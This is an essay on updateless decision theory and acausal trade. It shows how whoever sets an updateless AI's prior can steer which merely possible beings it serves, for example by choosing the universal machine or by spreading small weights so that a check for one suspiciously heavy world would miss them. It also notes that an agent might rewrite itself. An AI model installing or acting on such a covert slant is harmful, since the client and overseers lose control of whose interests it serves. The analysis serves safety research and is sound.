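# Manipulating an AI's acausal commitments by choosing its prior

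## Updateless agents and trade without contact

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will bring about. On the usual account, the agent updates its probabilities after each observation and takes the action that looks best under the updated probabilities. Since 2009, a number of theorists, many writing on the internet forum LessWrong, have worked on an agent that instead uses its initial probabilities to choose one complete plan. It keeps to that plan even after learning that some of the worlds it planned for never came about.

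An updateless agent's prior affects its decisions for as long as it runs. The prior can lead the agent to spend resources on beings it will never meet, or to give in to their threats, so whoever sets the prior can influence both behaviors. This problem concerns possible designs and does not assume that any AI system in use today reasons this way.

### Prior and policy

A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to possible worlds before observing anything. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does after each possible sequence of observations. For example, "take the umbrella if the forecast is for rain, otherwise leave it" is a policy for an agent that observes only the forecast.

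An *updateful agent* revises its probabilities on what it observes and then chooses the best action by the revised ones. An *updateless agent* follows the policy with the highest expected value by its prior, even after observations have ruled some worlds out. Side by side, the two rules are:

- Updateful: after observation o, take the action a that maximises Σ P(w | o) × U(w, a).
- Updateless: follow the policy π that maximises Σ P(w) × U(w, π).

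Both sums run over all possible worlds w. P(w) is the prior probability of a world, and P(w | o) is its probability after the observation o, which appears only in the first rule. U is the value, by the agent's own goals, of what happens in that world if the agent takes the action or follows the policy.

Wei Dai (2009) first described such an agent in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, though the name "updateless decision theory" came later, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai treated the agent as an algorithm and the possible worlds as computer programs, some of which run that algorithm. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the version that chooses whole policies. For every mapping f from inputs to outputs, the agent sums M(f, E) × U(E) over all E, where E is a joint history of all the programs, M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the agent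 implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the mapping with the highest total before it receives any input, and then only looks up the output which that mapping gives for each input.

An updateless agent can still learn from what it observes. In one of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white. Before each draw it must state the probability that the next ball is red, and its score rises with the probability it gave to the colour drawn. The best policy is to state the share of red among the remaining balls, which is 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An updateful agent would state the same probabilities.

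The two kinds of agent can choose differently only when an action taken after one observation affects outcomes in a world where the agent observes something else. Without such a link, the updateless sum splits into one piece for each observation. Each piece is the updateful agent's sum multiplied by a constant, the prior probability of that observation, so the same action maximises both.

### The counterfactual mugging

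*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case with such a link. Omega, a being that predicts choices reliably and never lies, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin that landed tails, and asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

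| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updateful agent that has seen tails sets the probability of heads to zero. It refuses to pay, because paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. An updateless agent also knows that the coin landed tails, but it pays because its calculation still gives the heads world its original weight of one half. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (cousin_it, 2010) argues that the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, that the two have equal weight, and that finding out which one the agent is in changes neither fact.

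In a postscript, Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic and gives the same result in nearly all branches of reality, so in effect nobody ever collects the $10,000. If the coin were truly random, then on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it would land heads in some branches, and the agent could be paying for the sake of a counterpart there. Because the coin is deterministic, the agent instead pays $100 for the sake of a world that exists only in its prior.

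### Why anyone would want such an agent

The two agents agree before the toss. If offered the game in advance, an updateful agent would also expect to gain $4,950 on average from a policy of paying and nothing from a policy of refusing. It would gladly bind itself to pay, for instance by signing a contract under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. (An agent that counts only the causal effects of its choices would sign only if the offer came before Omega had made its prediction.) But Omega presents the game unannounced, after the toss, when it is too late to sign anything. The updateful agent then refuses to pay, although it would earlier have paid to prevent that refusal.

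Theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, and avoiding it is the main argument for updatelessness. *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025), an entry in LessWrong's wiki, describes an updateless agent as one that behaves as if it had already made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of each one in advance. The entry also links dynamic inconsistency to AI safety, because an AI that expects to depart from its present plans has a reason to modify itself, and such self-modification is risky.

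The same property lets an agent keep plans that were best in advance, even when carrying them out leaves it worse off. Suppose Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Under standard game theory, it is irrational for Alice to follow through, because by then the pursuit only harms her. If Bob can foresee this, her warning won't deter him. An updateless Alice follows through if, under her prior, Bob seldom steals from people who follow through on such warnings. The policy is then worth having because she rarely has to pursue him.

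In the original mugging, a sceptic can say that an agent that refuses after seeing tails ends up $100 richer than one that pays. That reply doesn't work in a symmetric variant, where Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid on the other side. An agent that pays on both sides is certain to gain $9,900, while one that ignores the other side of the coin keeps its $100 and gets nothing more.

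Dai's first version chose single actions, but in 2010 he revised it to choose whole policies. The difference matters when an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. An agent that decides each case separately may take the $10 if its prior leads it to expect that it would take $10 in the other case. An agent that compares whole policies takes $20 in both cases.

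The objection to paying is that the agent in the tails world knows exactly what each action yields and takes the worse one. Some of the disagreement is about words, since nearly everyone accepts that before the toss it is better to be the kind of agent that pays, but they dispute whether the payment itself should be called rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes treating such behaviour as cooperation with one's past self rather than as a matter for the theory of rational choice. The label hardly matters to the designer of an AI, because the machine pays under either description.

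Other difficulties are substantive. Dai (2023), in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, wrote that he was "really not sure" that the updateless approach was on the right track. One open problem he lists concerns values that refer to the agent's own position, such as caring about what happens to *me, here*. People seem to have such values, but the updateless formula has no place for them. The formula also requires the agent to estimate what follows logically from its being one algorithm rather than another, and nobody has a satisfactory general theory of how to do that.

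### Trade without contact

Updateless reasoning also allows *acausal trade*, an exchange between agents who cannot interact, in which each acts for the other because it predicts that the other does likewise. The idea grew out of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both betrayed. Douglas Hofstadter used the term "superrationality" for the idea that players who know they reason alike can expect to choose alike, and so have reason to cooperate. Acausal trade does not require the parties to resemble each other, or even to have evidence that the other exists. Each only needs to give the other's existence some probability.

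*Acausal Trade* (2025), a second entry in the LessWrong wiki, sketches two agents, one whose goals require time and one whose goals require space. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a fair coin flip determines which of two worlds comes about. One world has plenty of space and contains only agent T, who wants time. The other has plenty of time and contains only agent S, who wants space. Each agent can use its surroundings to produce either 1 unit of what it values or 10 units of what the other values.

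If each works for itself, T's goals receive 1 unit in the space-rich world and nothing in the time-rich one, or 0.5 in expectation. If each works for the other, T's goals receive nothing in the space-rich world and 10 units in the time-rich one, or 5 in expectation. The same holds for S with the worlds reversed, so under the prior both do ten times better by working for each other.

Suppose the space-rich world is the actual one, so T exists but S does not and never will. An updateful T takes this into account and produces 1 unit for itself, while an updateless T still produces 10 units of what S would have wanted. S is then a *merely possible being*, an agent that exists in some world the prior gives weight to but not in the actual world. T's readiness to work for S is an *acausal commitment*, a part of an updateless agent's policy that benefits or obeys a being the agent has no contact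 with.

The bargain depends on each party predicting the other, because no court, reputation or threat of retaliation enforces it. If T planned to stop cooperating once it found itself in the space-rich world, it would gain nothing, because S would have predicted this and kept its resources for itself. The prediction need not be certain. If T gives probability q to S's returning the favour, and expects nothing from S if it does not trade, then trading is worth 5q to T's goals and working alone is worth 0.5, so trading is better when q exceeds one in ten. With less lopsided gains, the required confidence rises. The trade also fails if either party cannot model the other well enough, or is too weak to offer anything the other values.

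Some acausal trades do not require an updateless agent. An updateful agent may cooperate with a partner that exists in an unreachable region of the universe, as long as it treats its own choice as evidence of what the partner will choose. But it will stop cooperating with a merely possible partner once it learns that the partner does not exist. Only an agent that continues to act on its prior will keep its side of that bargain.

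### Where the prior comes from

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), a LessWrong post from the summer after Nesov's, asks where the two probabilities of one half in the calculation come from. The immediate answer is that Omega said the coin was fair, but outside such puzzles nobody gives the agent its probabilities.

A variant in the comments under Nesov's post shows how much an updateless agent's decision can depend on its prior. A second being, No-mega, gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability p to meeting No-mega and 1 − p to meeting Omega. With the original sums, the policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − p), and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × p. Paying is better when p is below about 0.33, and refusing is better when p is above that. If Omega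 then appears, an updateless agent that started with p at 0.2 pays and one that started at 0.5 refuses, although they have the same goals and have seen the same thing, and more evidence that they are facing Omega will not change either decision.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith does not think that burning money for certain is a decisive objection to policies of this kind, but he questions the standpoint from which we are supposed to judge them. In the mugging, the agent is supposed to judge the policy from a time just before the coin toss. The agent could also go back further, to childhood or to some state before birth, and it is unclear whether an agent in that state would even know elementary logic. A person who grew up in a religion they have since rejected may not want to live by the policy that looked best to them then. Often no such earlier moment exists, because the agent never knew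 the rules of Omega's game before learning how the coin landed. The prior is then a viewpoint that nobody ever held, and Carlsmith sees no settled way to identify it or to work out which policy would look best from it.

A human can leave that question open, but the builder of an updateless agent has to settle it, because the agent needs a prior before it can choose anything. In Dai's design, the algorithm comes with a list of the world-programs it cares about and a utility function over how they run. If its makers don't know which program is the real universe, they can express what they want as a probability distribution over the list. A comment under the post proposes a more direct rule, "do what my creator would want me to do." The agent works out what its creator, given unlimited time, would have written down in advance as the best response to every possible input. Such an agent pays Omega,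 because paying had the highest expected value for the creator when the code was written. Under this rule, the creator's expectations govern the agent's choices.

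## How the prior decides which possible beings an updateless agent serves

An updateless agent serves a merely possible being when its prior makes the exchange look worthwhile, and a short calculation shows how much weight that takes. Consider a policy with a cost c in the actual world, where the agent works for the other being, and a benefit g in another world, where that being works for the agent. Both amounts count value by the agent's own goals. The prior gives the actual world a weight of a and the other world a weight of b. If the policy makes no difference anywhere else, adopting it adds b × g to the agent's expected value and takes away a × c. The agent therefore adopts the policy when

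b × g > a × c, or equivalently b/a > c/g.

The left side of the second inequality is the prior's odds for the other world against the actual one. In the counterfactual mugging, c is 100 and g is 10,000, so the threshold is odds of 1 to 100. A fair coin gives odds of 1 to 1, which is 100 times the threshold, so the agent pays.

| Prior odds, other world to actual world | b × g, in proportion | a × c, in proportion | What the agent does |
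|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 200 | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 | 200 × 100 = 20,000 | Refuses the policy |
| 1 : 100 | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 | 100 × 100 = 10,000 | Is indifferent |
| 1 : 50 | 1 × 10,000 = 10,000 | 50 × 100 = 5,000 | Adopts the policy |

If the prior contains only these two worlds, moving the odds from 1:200 to 1:50 raises the probability of the other world from about 0.5% to about 2%, and this small change reverses the policy.

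No later observation changes the policy back. Even if the agent sees conclusive proof that the other world is not the actual one, the prior weights a and b stay the same, and the policy already specifies what to do after seeing such proof. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski illustrates this in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* with a counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega returns every week, explains that it is still using the same coin toss, and asks for another $100. Had the coin landed heads, it would have paid out $10,000 every week instead. The comparison between the two worlds is the same each time, so the updateless agent keeps paying. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000, even though it has known about the coin toss since the first week.

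All of this assumes that the agent stays updateless. Demski suspects that an agent with a very broad prior would rewrite itself into something else, and he knew of no theorem ruling this out when he wrote the essay. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results on when agents of several updateless types would keep their properties over time. These results depend on their assumptions, so it remains open how long a real system would keep its original policy.

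### Why the same change hardly matters to an updateful agent

An updateful agent that knows which world it is in refuses the policy whether the odds started at 1:200 or at 1:50.

The evidence need not be conclusive. Suppose the agent's observations are a million times more probable in the actual world than in the other one. Updating divides the odds of the other world by a million, so 1:200 becomes 1:200 million and 1:50 becomes 1:50 million. The odds are still four times higher with the designer's change, but both are now far below the threshold of 1:100. One more observation that is four times as probable in the actual world would cancel the change.

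*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a general convergence result for a predictor that averages over a list of hypotheses. After each outcome, the predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave that outcome, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If the true hypothesis is on the list with any positive weight, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

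He also bounds the loss that a low starting weight can cause. Under logarithmic loss, a forecaster who gave probability p to the actual outcome loses −log p. Over any sequence of outcomes, the predictor's total loss exceeds that of a hypothesis with starting weight w by at most −log w. In bits, this bound is about 5.6 for a weight of 1/50 and about 7.6 for a weight of 1/200, so cutting the weight to a quarter adds two bits to the bound, however long the sequence. The updateless agent's losses in the endless mugging have no such bound, because it pays again every week.

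The contrast depends on whether the agent gets evidence that distinguishes the worlds. An updateful agent that trades with a partner in an unreachable part of the universe may never learn whether the partner exists. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a formal treatment of such trades, finds that an agent can gain more from trade with another type of agent when it thinks that type is more likely. Without such evidence, the prior keeps affecting an updateful agent too.

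### Support, weights and links

One way for a designer to move a policy across the threshold is to change the prior's support, the set of worlds with more than zero probability. If a world's weight b is zero, then b × g is zero for every finite offer g, so no being in that world can influence the agent. If b is positive, however small, some offer would in principle be large enough. At odds of one to a billion, a being would have to offer more than $100 billion in its own world to get $100 of service in this one. If the agent's utility has an upper limit, it can't value any offer above that limit, so a very low weight works as well as zero.

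The prior's support matters to an updateful agent as well, because a weight of zero stays zero after any amount of evidence. But a broad prior is riskier for an updateless agent. In a dialogue in his essay, Demski imagines that people know the correct human utility function and how to build an updateless agent, and have only the prior left to choose. One speaker warns that too broad a prior would sacrifice value to worlds the makers don't believe in. But if the prior contains too much knowledge, the agent will turn down exchanges that its makers would have endorsed.

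The designer can also change the weights without changing the support. Because a and b enter the condition as a ratio, lowering the weight of the actual world has the same effect as raising the weight of the other one. Many small weights can add up. A thousand worlds at odds of 1 to 50,000 each, all offering $10,000 for the same policy, have the same effect as one such world at odds of 1 to 50. Checking the prior for a single suspiciously heavy world would therefore miss this kind of manipulation.

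Doubling the weight b has the same effect on the policy as doubling the value g, so a designer could leave the probabilities unchanged and instead have the utility function count what happens in the favoured world twice.

The link between the agent's policy and events elsewhere gives the designer another setting. The calculation so far assumed that the being in the other world delivers g if the agent has the policy and nothing if it doesn't. A less reliable predictor sometimes gets this wrong. Let r be the amount by which having the policy raises the probability of receiving g in that world. The condition then becomes

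b × r × g > a × c.

At odds of 1:50, with the same cost and benefit, the agent adopts the policy only if r is above one half. A designer could therefore make the agent adopt the policy by raising r from 0.4 to 0.6, without changing the odds.

Evidence may never correct the assumed value of r. The agent cannot visit the other world to check whether the beings there predict it well, and if that world is not the actual one, there are no predictions to check. Demski calls these links between worlds "cross-branch entanglements" and regards them as always subjective. In the counterfactual mugging, Omega's simulation matters because the agent believes the simulation matches what the agent would really have done.

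### The programming language of a universal prior

A designer might hope to avoid all these choices by using a universal prior, which gives every computable world a weight that falls with the length of the shortest program producing it. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives the standard rule, under which a program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each additional bit halves the weight. A world's total weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it, which equals the weight of the shortest one up to a constant factor.

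A program's length depends on the programming language. The theory uses a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, and choosing the machine amounts to choosing the language. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) explains, switching machines changes program lengths by at most an additive constant, so it changes the weights by at most a constant factor. A difference of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024.

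Suppose that two languages can express exactly the same worlds. In the first, the shortest program for the other world is 14 bits longer than the shortest program for the actual world, so the odds are 1 to 16,384 and the agent refuses the policy that gives up 100 and yields 10,000. In the second, the gap is only 4 bits, so the odds are 1 to 16 and the agent adopts the policy.

A designer can make the prior favour a world by giving that world a short code. Young describes universal machines that read an opening code, use it to look up another machine, and then imitate that machine. The designer decides which machines get the short codes. The weights of all programs cannot add up to more than one, so a shorter code for one world leaves less weight for the rest.

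The choice of universal machine matters more for an updateless agent than for a predictor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that algorithmic information theorists usually call the choice "largely insignificant", since they prove theorems that hold for every universal machine. This is reasonable for a predictor, at least in the long run, because a poor choice raises the bound on its total error by a finite amount that does not grow with more data, although that amount can be arbitrarily large if the machine is bad enough. For an updateless agent, the same constant factor appears in the ratio b/a, and no amount of data removes it.

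Even for agents that do update, the choice of universal machine can affect actions much more than it affects predictions. AIXI is a theoretical agent that updates a universal prior on what it observes and then maximises expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that "unlucky or adversarial choices" of the machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically.

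One lemma in their paper shows that universality guarantees little about a prior. A universal prior only has to give positive weight to every environment in the class, with a total of at most one. Halving all the weights of any such prior and giving the freed half to a single environment of your choice therefore produces another universal prior. By the threshold calculation, an updateless agent with that prior would do nearly anything that produced enough utility in the chosen environment.

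It would help if one machine were the natural choice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine each be able to run the other's programs using only a short translator. This limits how far the odds between two worlds can move. If each translator takes 5 bits, one world's program can get at most 5 bits shorter while the other's gets 5 bits longer, so the odds change by a factor of at most 1,024. Real translators are far longer. Someone must also still choose the reference machine, so the thesis concludes that the requirement only moves the problem.

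### Lizard World

Demski's main example shows how a broad prior can affect an updateless agent when nobody has tampered with that prior. Theorists usually say that an updateless agent pays in the counterfactual mugging, but Demski points out that this assumes nothing else in the agent's prior gives it a stronger reason to refuse. He finds that implausible for a realistic agent, which has existed for some time and has gathered evidence that it now faces Omega's offer.

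He asks the reader to imagine a prior that gave a probability of one half to ending up in Lizard World rather than on Earth. The lizards there value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and will greatly reward the agent if its policy agrees with what an updateful agent would do. They have to make an exception for their own offer, because rewarding an agent in Lizard World for its conduct on Earth is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging, which a consistently updateful agent on Earth would ignore.

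The agent is on Earth and knows it. Omega appears and asks for $100. The updateless agent refuses if the lizards' reward is large enough, because refusing is part of the policy that does best across both worlds.

With the sums used earlier, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 on Earth. If Earth and Lizard World have equal weights, the agent therefore refuses to pay whenever the lizards' reward exceeds $4,950. If Lizard World has a weight of 1% and Earth has 99%, the reward has to exceed $490,050. An observer on Earth would see the agent refuse Omega, as an updateful agent would, but its reason would be the reward from lizards that don't exist.

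Demski thinks the problem is hard to avoid because an agent needs a broad prior to learn. If it starts out certain about its surroundings, it cannot discover that it was wrong. But a broad prior such as Solomonoff's gives some weight to many strange worlds, and an updateless agent will obey "random imperatives from imaginary Lizards."

A commenter asked whether this was special to updateless agents. Someone who updates might also avoid apples for life, because they might still believe that a god who otherwise never intervenes will reward people after death for not eating them. Leike and Hutter had already proved a result of this kind, using what they call the dogmatic prior. For any computable policy, they build an environment that behaves like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever if the agent ever departs from it.

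AIXI starts with a high weight on this environment. Following the chosen policy never lowers that weight, because the environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same observations along that policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the ordinary mixture keeps about 1% of the weight, departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.01. AIXI will obey as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than that.

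Demski accepts that updateful agents have this problem but thinks updateless agents have a worse one. With an updateful agent, evidence can count against the apple-hating god if the hypothesis makes any checkable predictions. A prior that favours simple hypotheses may also give it little weight. And the agent's makers can correct its estimates of how good or bad outcomes are. None of this helps against the lizards, because only the prior probability of Lizard World counts, and neither evidence nor corrected estimates change it.

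Demski doubts that simplicity rules out such worlds in particular, although he treats this as debatable. If the lizards reward conduct in many worlds, their program can be short because it need not single out Earth. But if utility is bounded, they must spread a limited reward over all those worlds, which weakens the incentive on Earth. They could avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse in every world.

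AIXI can escape some bad priors if its designers make it explore by trying actions that look unpromising. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts on it for a while. An agent that tries a forbidden action and keeps receiving rewards learns that the threatened hell does not exist. The updateless agent has nothing similar to learn from exploring, because it already knows that there are no lizards on Earth.

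Another commenter objected that the lizards need not have any overall effect. For every world that rewards a policy there may be an opposite world that punishes it, and the agent changes its behaviour only if one side outweighs the other. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but still thought it improbable that everything would cancel. Unless someone designed the prior with this problem in mind, he expected that in many situations, worlds that are delusional from our point of view would influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world.

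The opposing worlds don't have to cancel exactly for the agent to behave well. The remainder only has to be smaller than a × c, the weighted loss from the policy in the actual world. When c is small, this leaves little room for error. Weights in a universal prior also come in coarse steps, so if each opposing world has only one program, their weights are either equal or differ by at least a factor of two.

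Demski was concerned with weights that nobody had chosen. The same arithmetic shows that a designer could break the balance on purpose, without removing any world from the prior. Suppose one world rewards the policy with $10,000, another penalises it by $10,000, and both stand at odds of 1:50 against the actual world. For each unit of weight on the actual world, the reward contributes +200 and the penalty −200. These cancel, and the policy costs 100, so the agent refuses it. If the designer picks a language in which the program for the penalising world is two bits longer, that world's weight falls to a quarter of what it was, and its odds to 1:200. The penalty then contributes only −50, leaving a balance of +150, which exceeds the cost of 100, so the agent adopts the policy.

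### Deals made before anyone exists

In the cases so far, the agent served another being because it expected this to advance its own goals in some other world. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 series of posts *Acausal Trade*, which shares its title with the wiki entry, examines a much broader idea called a *pre-existence deal*, in which all possible agents behave as if they had agreed on terms before any of them existed. They combine their goals into one joint utility function, weighted by a shared prior over which agents might come to exist, and whichever agents come to exist maximise it.

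Armstrong pictures the parties as waiting souls who negotiate before the universe begins, without knowing who will be born. This resembles John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose the rules of a society before learning their own place in it. If two possible agents A and B gave equal weight to each other's goals, an agent with almost no chance of existing would count as much as one that was nearly certain to. The sensible alternative is to weight each agent's utility by its probability of existing and maximise

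p(A) × u(A) + p(B) × u(B).

If agent A comes to exist, it then works for B's goals until it would have to give up more than p(B)/p(A) units of its own to gain one more unit for B.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Exactly one of A and B will exist, and whichever does will control 100 units of energy. A wants the energy for gardens and B wants it for music. Each cares about the total amount of gardens or music, respectively, including in worlds where it does not exist. Under the deal, the one that exists divides the energy to maximise the joint function.

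| Prior probability of A | Energy for gardens if utility rises in proportion to energy | Energy for gardens if utility is the square root of energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5.9 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 30.8 |
| 0.5 | any amount | 50 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 69.2 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 94.1 |

The agent divides the energy the same way regardless of who actually exists. If utility rises in proportion to energy, the more probable agent gets everything, and moving A's probability from 0.49 to 0.51 shifts all 100 units from music to gardens. With square-root utility, where each additional unit of energy adds less than the one before, both goods get a share. The ratio of energy for gardens to energy for music is then the square of the ratio of A's probability to the other agent's.

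The square-root version also shows why someone might want such a deal. Acting alone, A would spend all 100 units on gardens if A existed, so at even odds its expected utility is 0.5 × √100 = 5. Under the deal, gardens get 50 units whether A or B exists, which raises A's expected utility to √50, or about 7.1, and B gains just as much.

With proportional utility, the deal may not benefit both sides. When A's probability is 0.6, B would expect 40 units of music without the deal but gets none under it. In another post of the *Acausal Trade* series, Armstrong considers agents that join a trade only if it leaves them better off than no trade, and B would refuse on those terms. The deal also requires a common prior, which agents who have never met may not have.

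Armstrong mainly objects that no existing agent gains by joining. He compares the deal to insurance against never existing, which always comes too late. An agent can commit to paying Omega before an ordinary coin toss, but if the toss decides whether the agent will exist, the agent already knows the result by the time it can commit to anything. If Omega tells you that you had an even chance of being born with radically different and stupid values, you gain nothing by starting to serve them.

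Armstrong argues against one possible answer, that the agent should commit itself while it is still uncertain. He uses a version of the mugging that replaces the coin toss with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323. The agent may briefly not know the product and could promise payment then, but he thinks it should do the multiplication instead.

An agent that stays out of the deal also has no reason to regret it later. Armstrong sees no pressure on it to modify itself, since refusing never leaves an existing agent worse off.

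Armstrong also considers trade among only the agents that exist, where each agent's utility counts only if that agent exists at some point. If A and B can't both exist, whichever does exist can ignore the other, and in the energy example that agent gets all 100 units. If both might exist, trade is possible but shrinks quickly as they become less likely to exist. Each gives less because the other may not exist to benefit, and each also expects less in return. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* confirms it for agents with square-root utilities. The waiting souls avoid it because they settle the terms without knowing who will exist.

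He allows some exceptions. If someone simulated both agents before either existed, the simulations could benefit from making a deal, and an agent unsure whether it was such a simulation might benefit too. A large network of agents that punished outsiders could make joining worthwhile. If all possible worlds are real and the agent cares about what happens in them, the deal is ordinary acausal trade with partners who exist.

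The objection is strong against the claim that a rational agent must join, but weaker once a designer is involved, because a designer can write the joint function into an agent before it runs, whether or not the agent would profit from it. Armstrong concludes that humans need not accept such deals, and "neither do the agents that we create." That leaves the decision with the designers. If they install the square-root version with a probability of 0.2 for A, and A's world turns out to be the actual one, the agent will spend about 6 units of energy on gardens and 94 on music that nobody there wants.

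## When setting a prior counts as manipulation

Anyone who designs an updateless agent gives it a prior, and that prior affects which merely possible beings the agent serves. If some choices of prior count as manipulation, something other than this influence must distinguish them from ordinary design.

Most philosophical writing about manipulation concerns people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates ordinary manipulation, such as guilt trips and nagging, from *global manipulation*, in which someone programs or reprograms all or most of an agent's mental states. By that definition, every developer who sets an AI's prior is a global manipulator, even an honest one. Accounts that define manipulation as influence that bypasses the target's reasoning also count every such developer as a manipulator, because an agent reasons from its prior and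 so cannot be argued into its first one.

The fact that somebody must set the prior doesn't mean that no choice of prior can be manipulative. The entry discusses a similar defense of nudges, the subtle influences that institutions use to steer people's choices. On this defense, a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it might as well be the healthy food. The entry gives the counterexample of a man on a subway car so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He uses the crush to push a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, and the push isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable.

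But the rival was already on his way to an interview, and the push made him late. An agent without a prior has no plans to disrupt. Whether a slanted prior wrongs anyone, and if so whom, depends on what a prior is.

### Three views of what a prior is

Suppose a client hires an engineer to build an updateless agent that will manage 100 units of energy. The agent can spend them on the client's needs or on music for a merely possible being, who would in return produce 10,000 units of what the client wants in the being's own world. The amounts are the same as in the counterfactual mugging, so the agent again chooses music only if its prior odds that the being exists are above 1 to 100. The client and the engineer would both put the odds at 1 to 200, but the engineer sets the agent's prior odds at 1 to 50.

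If a prior is a belief, this resembles deception, because the engineer makes the agent act on a probability the engineer thinks is false. The resemblance is imperfect because the agent had no earlier belief to corrupt, and once it observes its surroundings, it knows that the music lover does not exist. It is wrong only about how likely the other world was before anyone looked.

It is also hard to say what would make those odds false. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai points out that a prior should represent total ignorance, yet any particular prior contains some information. For example, you can tell from a universal prior which universal Turing machine was used to define it. Dai considers the reply that evolution built useful information into human priors, but then evolution was doing something like updating, and the same question applies to the prior it started from.

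Dai leans towards a different view, on which all possible worlds are real and the probability of each measures how much the agent cares about it. Arbitrary weights trouble him less on this view, because people may have arbitrary values. The view also suits an updateless agent, which keeps giving weight to a world after learning that it isn't the actual one. This would be strange if the weight were a belief about which world is actual, but it makes sense if the weight measures how much the agent cares about that world.

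If Dai is right, odds of 1 to 50 make the agent care four times as much about the music lover's world, relative to the client's, as the client does, but they are not false. The engineer has chosen some of the agent's values, which somebody had to do, and it is hard to see what the agent could complain about. The client can complain, though, because they ordered an agent to act for them and got one that partly acts for somebody else.

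A commenter objected that if the weights are a matter of taste, one might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior under which everything turns out well. Dai replied that people do not care only about such worlds. Someone who became convinced that all possible worlds are real would probably not put all their money into lottery tickets. By the same reasoning, an engineer can get the weights wrong even if no weights are correct in themselves, because the client already cares about some worlds more than others and the engineer's weights may not match.

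Some priors might also be correct in a stronger sense. Abram Demski defends this possibility in a dialogue in his essay on updatelessness, calling the standard "subjectively objective", a phrase from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Probability is Subjectively Objective*. Demski argues that anyone who asks which prior an updateless agent should use is already asking for a standard, and that accuracy alone cannot supply it. A perfectly accurate prior would assign probability 1 to the actual result of each coin toss, so no coin would count as fair. He suggests calling a toss fair if it fits naturally into a sequence whose frequencies approach 50–50 and which has no other pattern that a reasoner of limited intelligence could exploit. Dai also said, in a comment on the essay, that he was not sure priors are subjective. He now considers working out what they should contain to be part of philosophy.

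If there is a correct prior, manipulation means knowingly departing from it, but nobody can yet say what the correct prior is. David Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, imagines a friend who gives a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi thinks the friend is wrong in some important sense, not just expressing a taste, but he finds no formal prior that would prove it, since some universal machine has Bigfoot built into its language. Enough evidence would eventually correct the friend, but Matolcsi has to decide today whether to open the door. With a standard this vague, we can reject the Bigfoot prior, but we could hardly settle a dispute between two careful engineers over whether the prior odds should be 1 to 50 or 1 to 200.

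### Hanson's argument from the origins of priors

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), the economist Robin Hanson gives an argument that an agent cannot rationally keep its prior after learning that an interested party set it, although his subject is disagreement between people. The argument runs as follows.

1. A prior has an origin, for instance in genes or culture, and an agent can have beliefs about how that process works.
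2. Standard models leave no room for such beliefs, because every agent in them is certain of everyone's prior. Hanson therefore imagines a *pre-agent* that does not yet know which priors nature will hand out. Its *pre-prior*, q, covers every combination of a state of the world and an assignment of priors.
3. When the pre-agent learns the assignment, its probabilities must match the agent's prior. For any event E and any assignment p in which the agent receives the prior pᵢ, q(E | p) = pᵢ(E). Hanson calls this condition *pre-rationality*.
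4. It follows that the agent must see its own prior as tracking the truth. It must believe that its prior would have favoured E more strongly only in situations where E really was more likely. Once it knows its own prior, other agents' priors can tell it nothing more about E.
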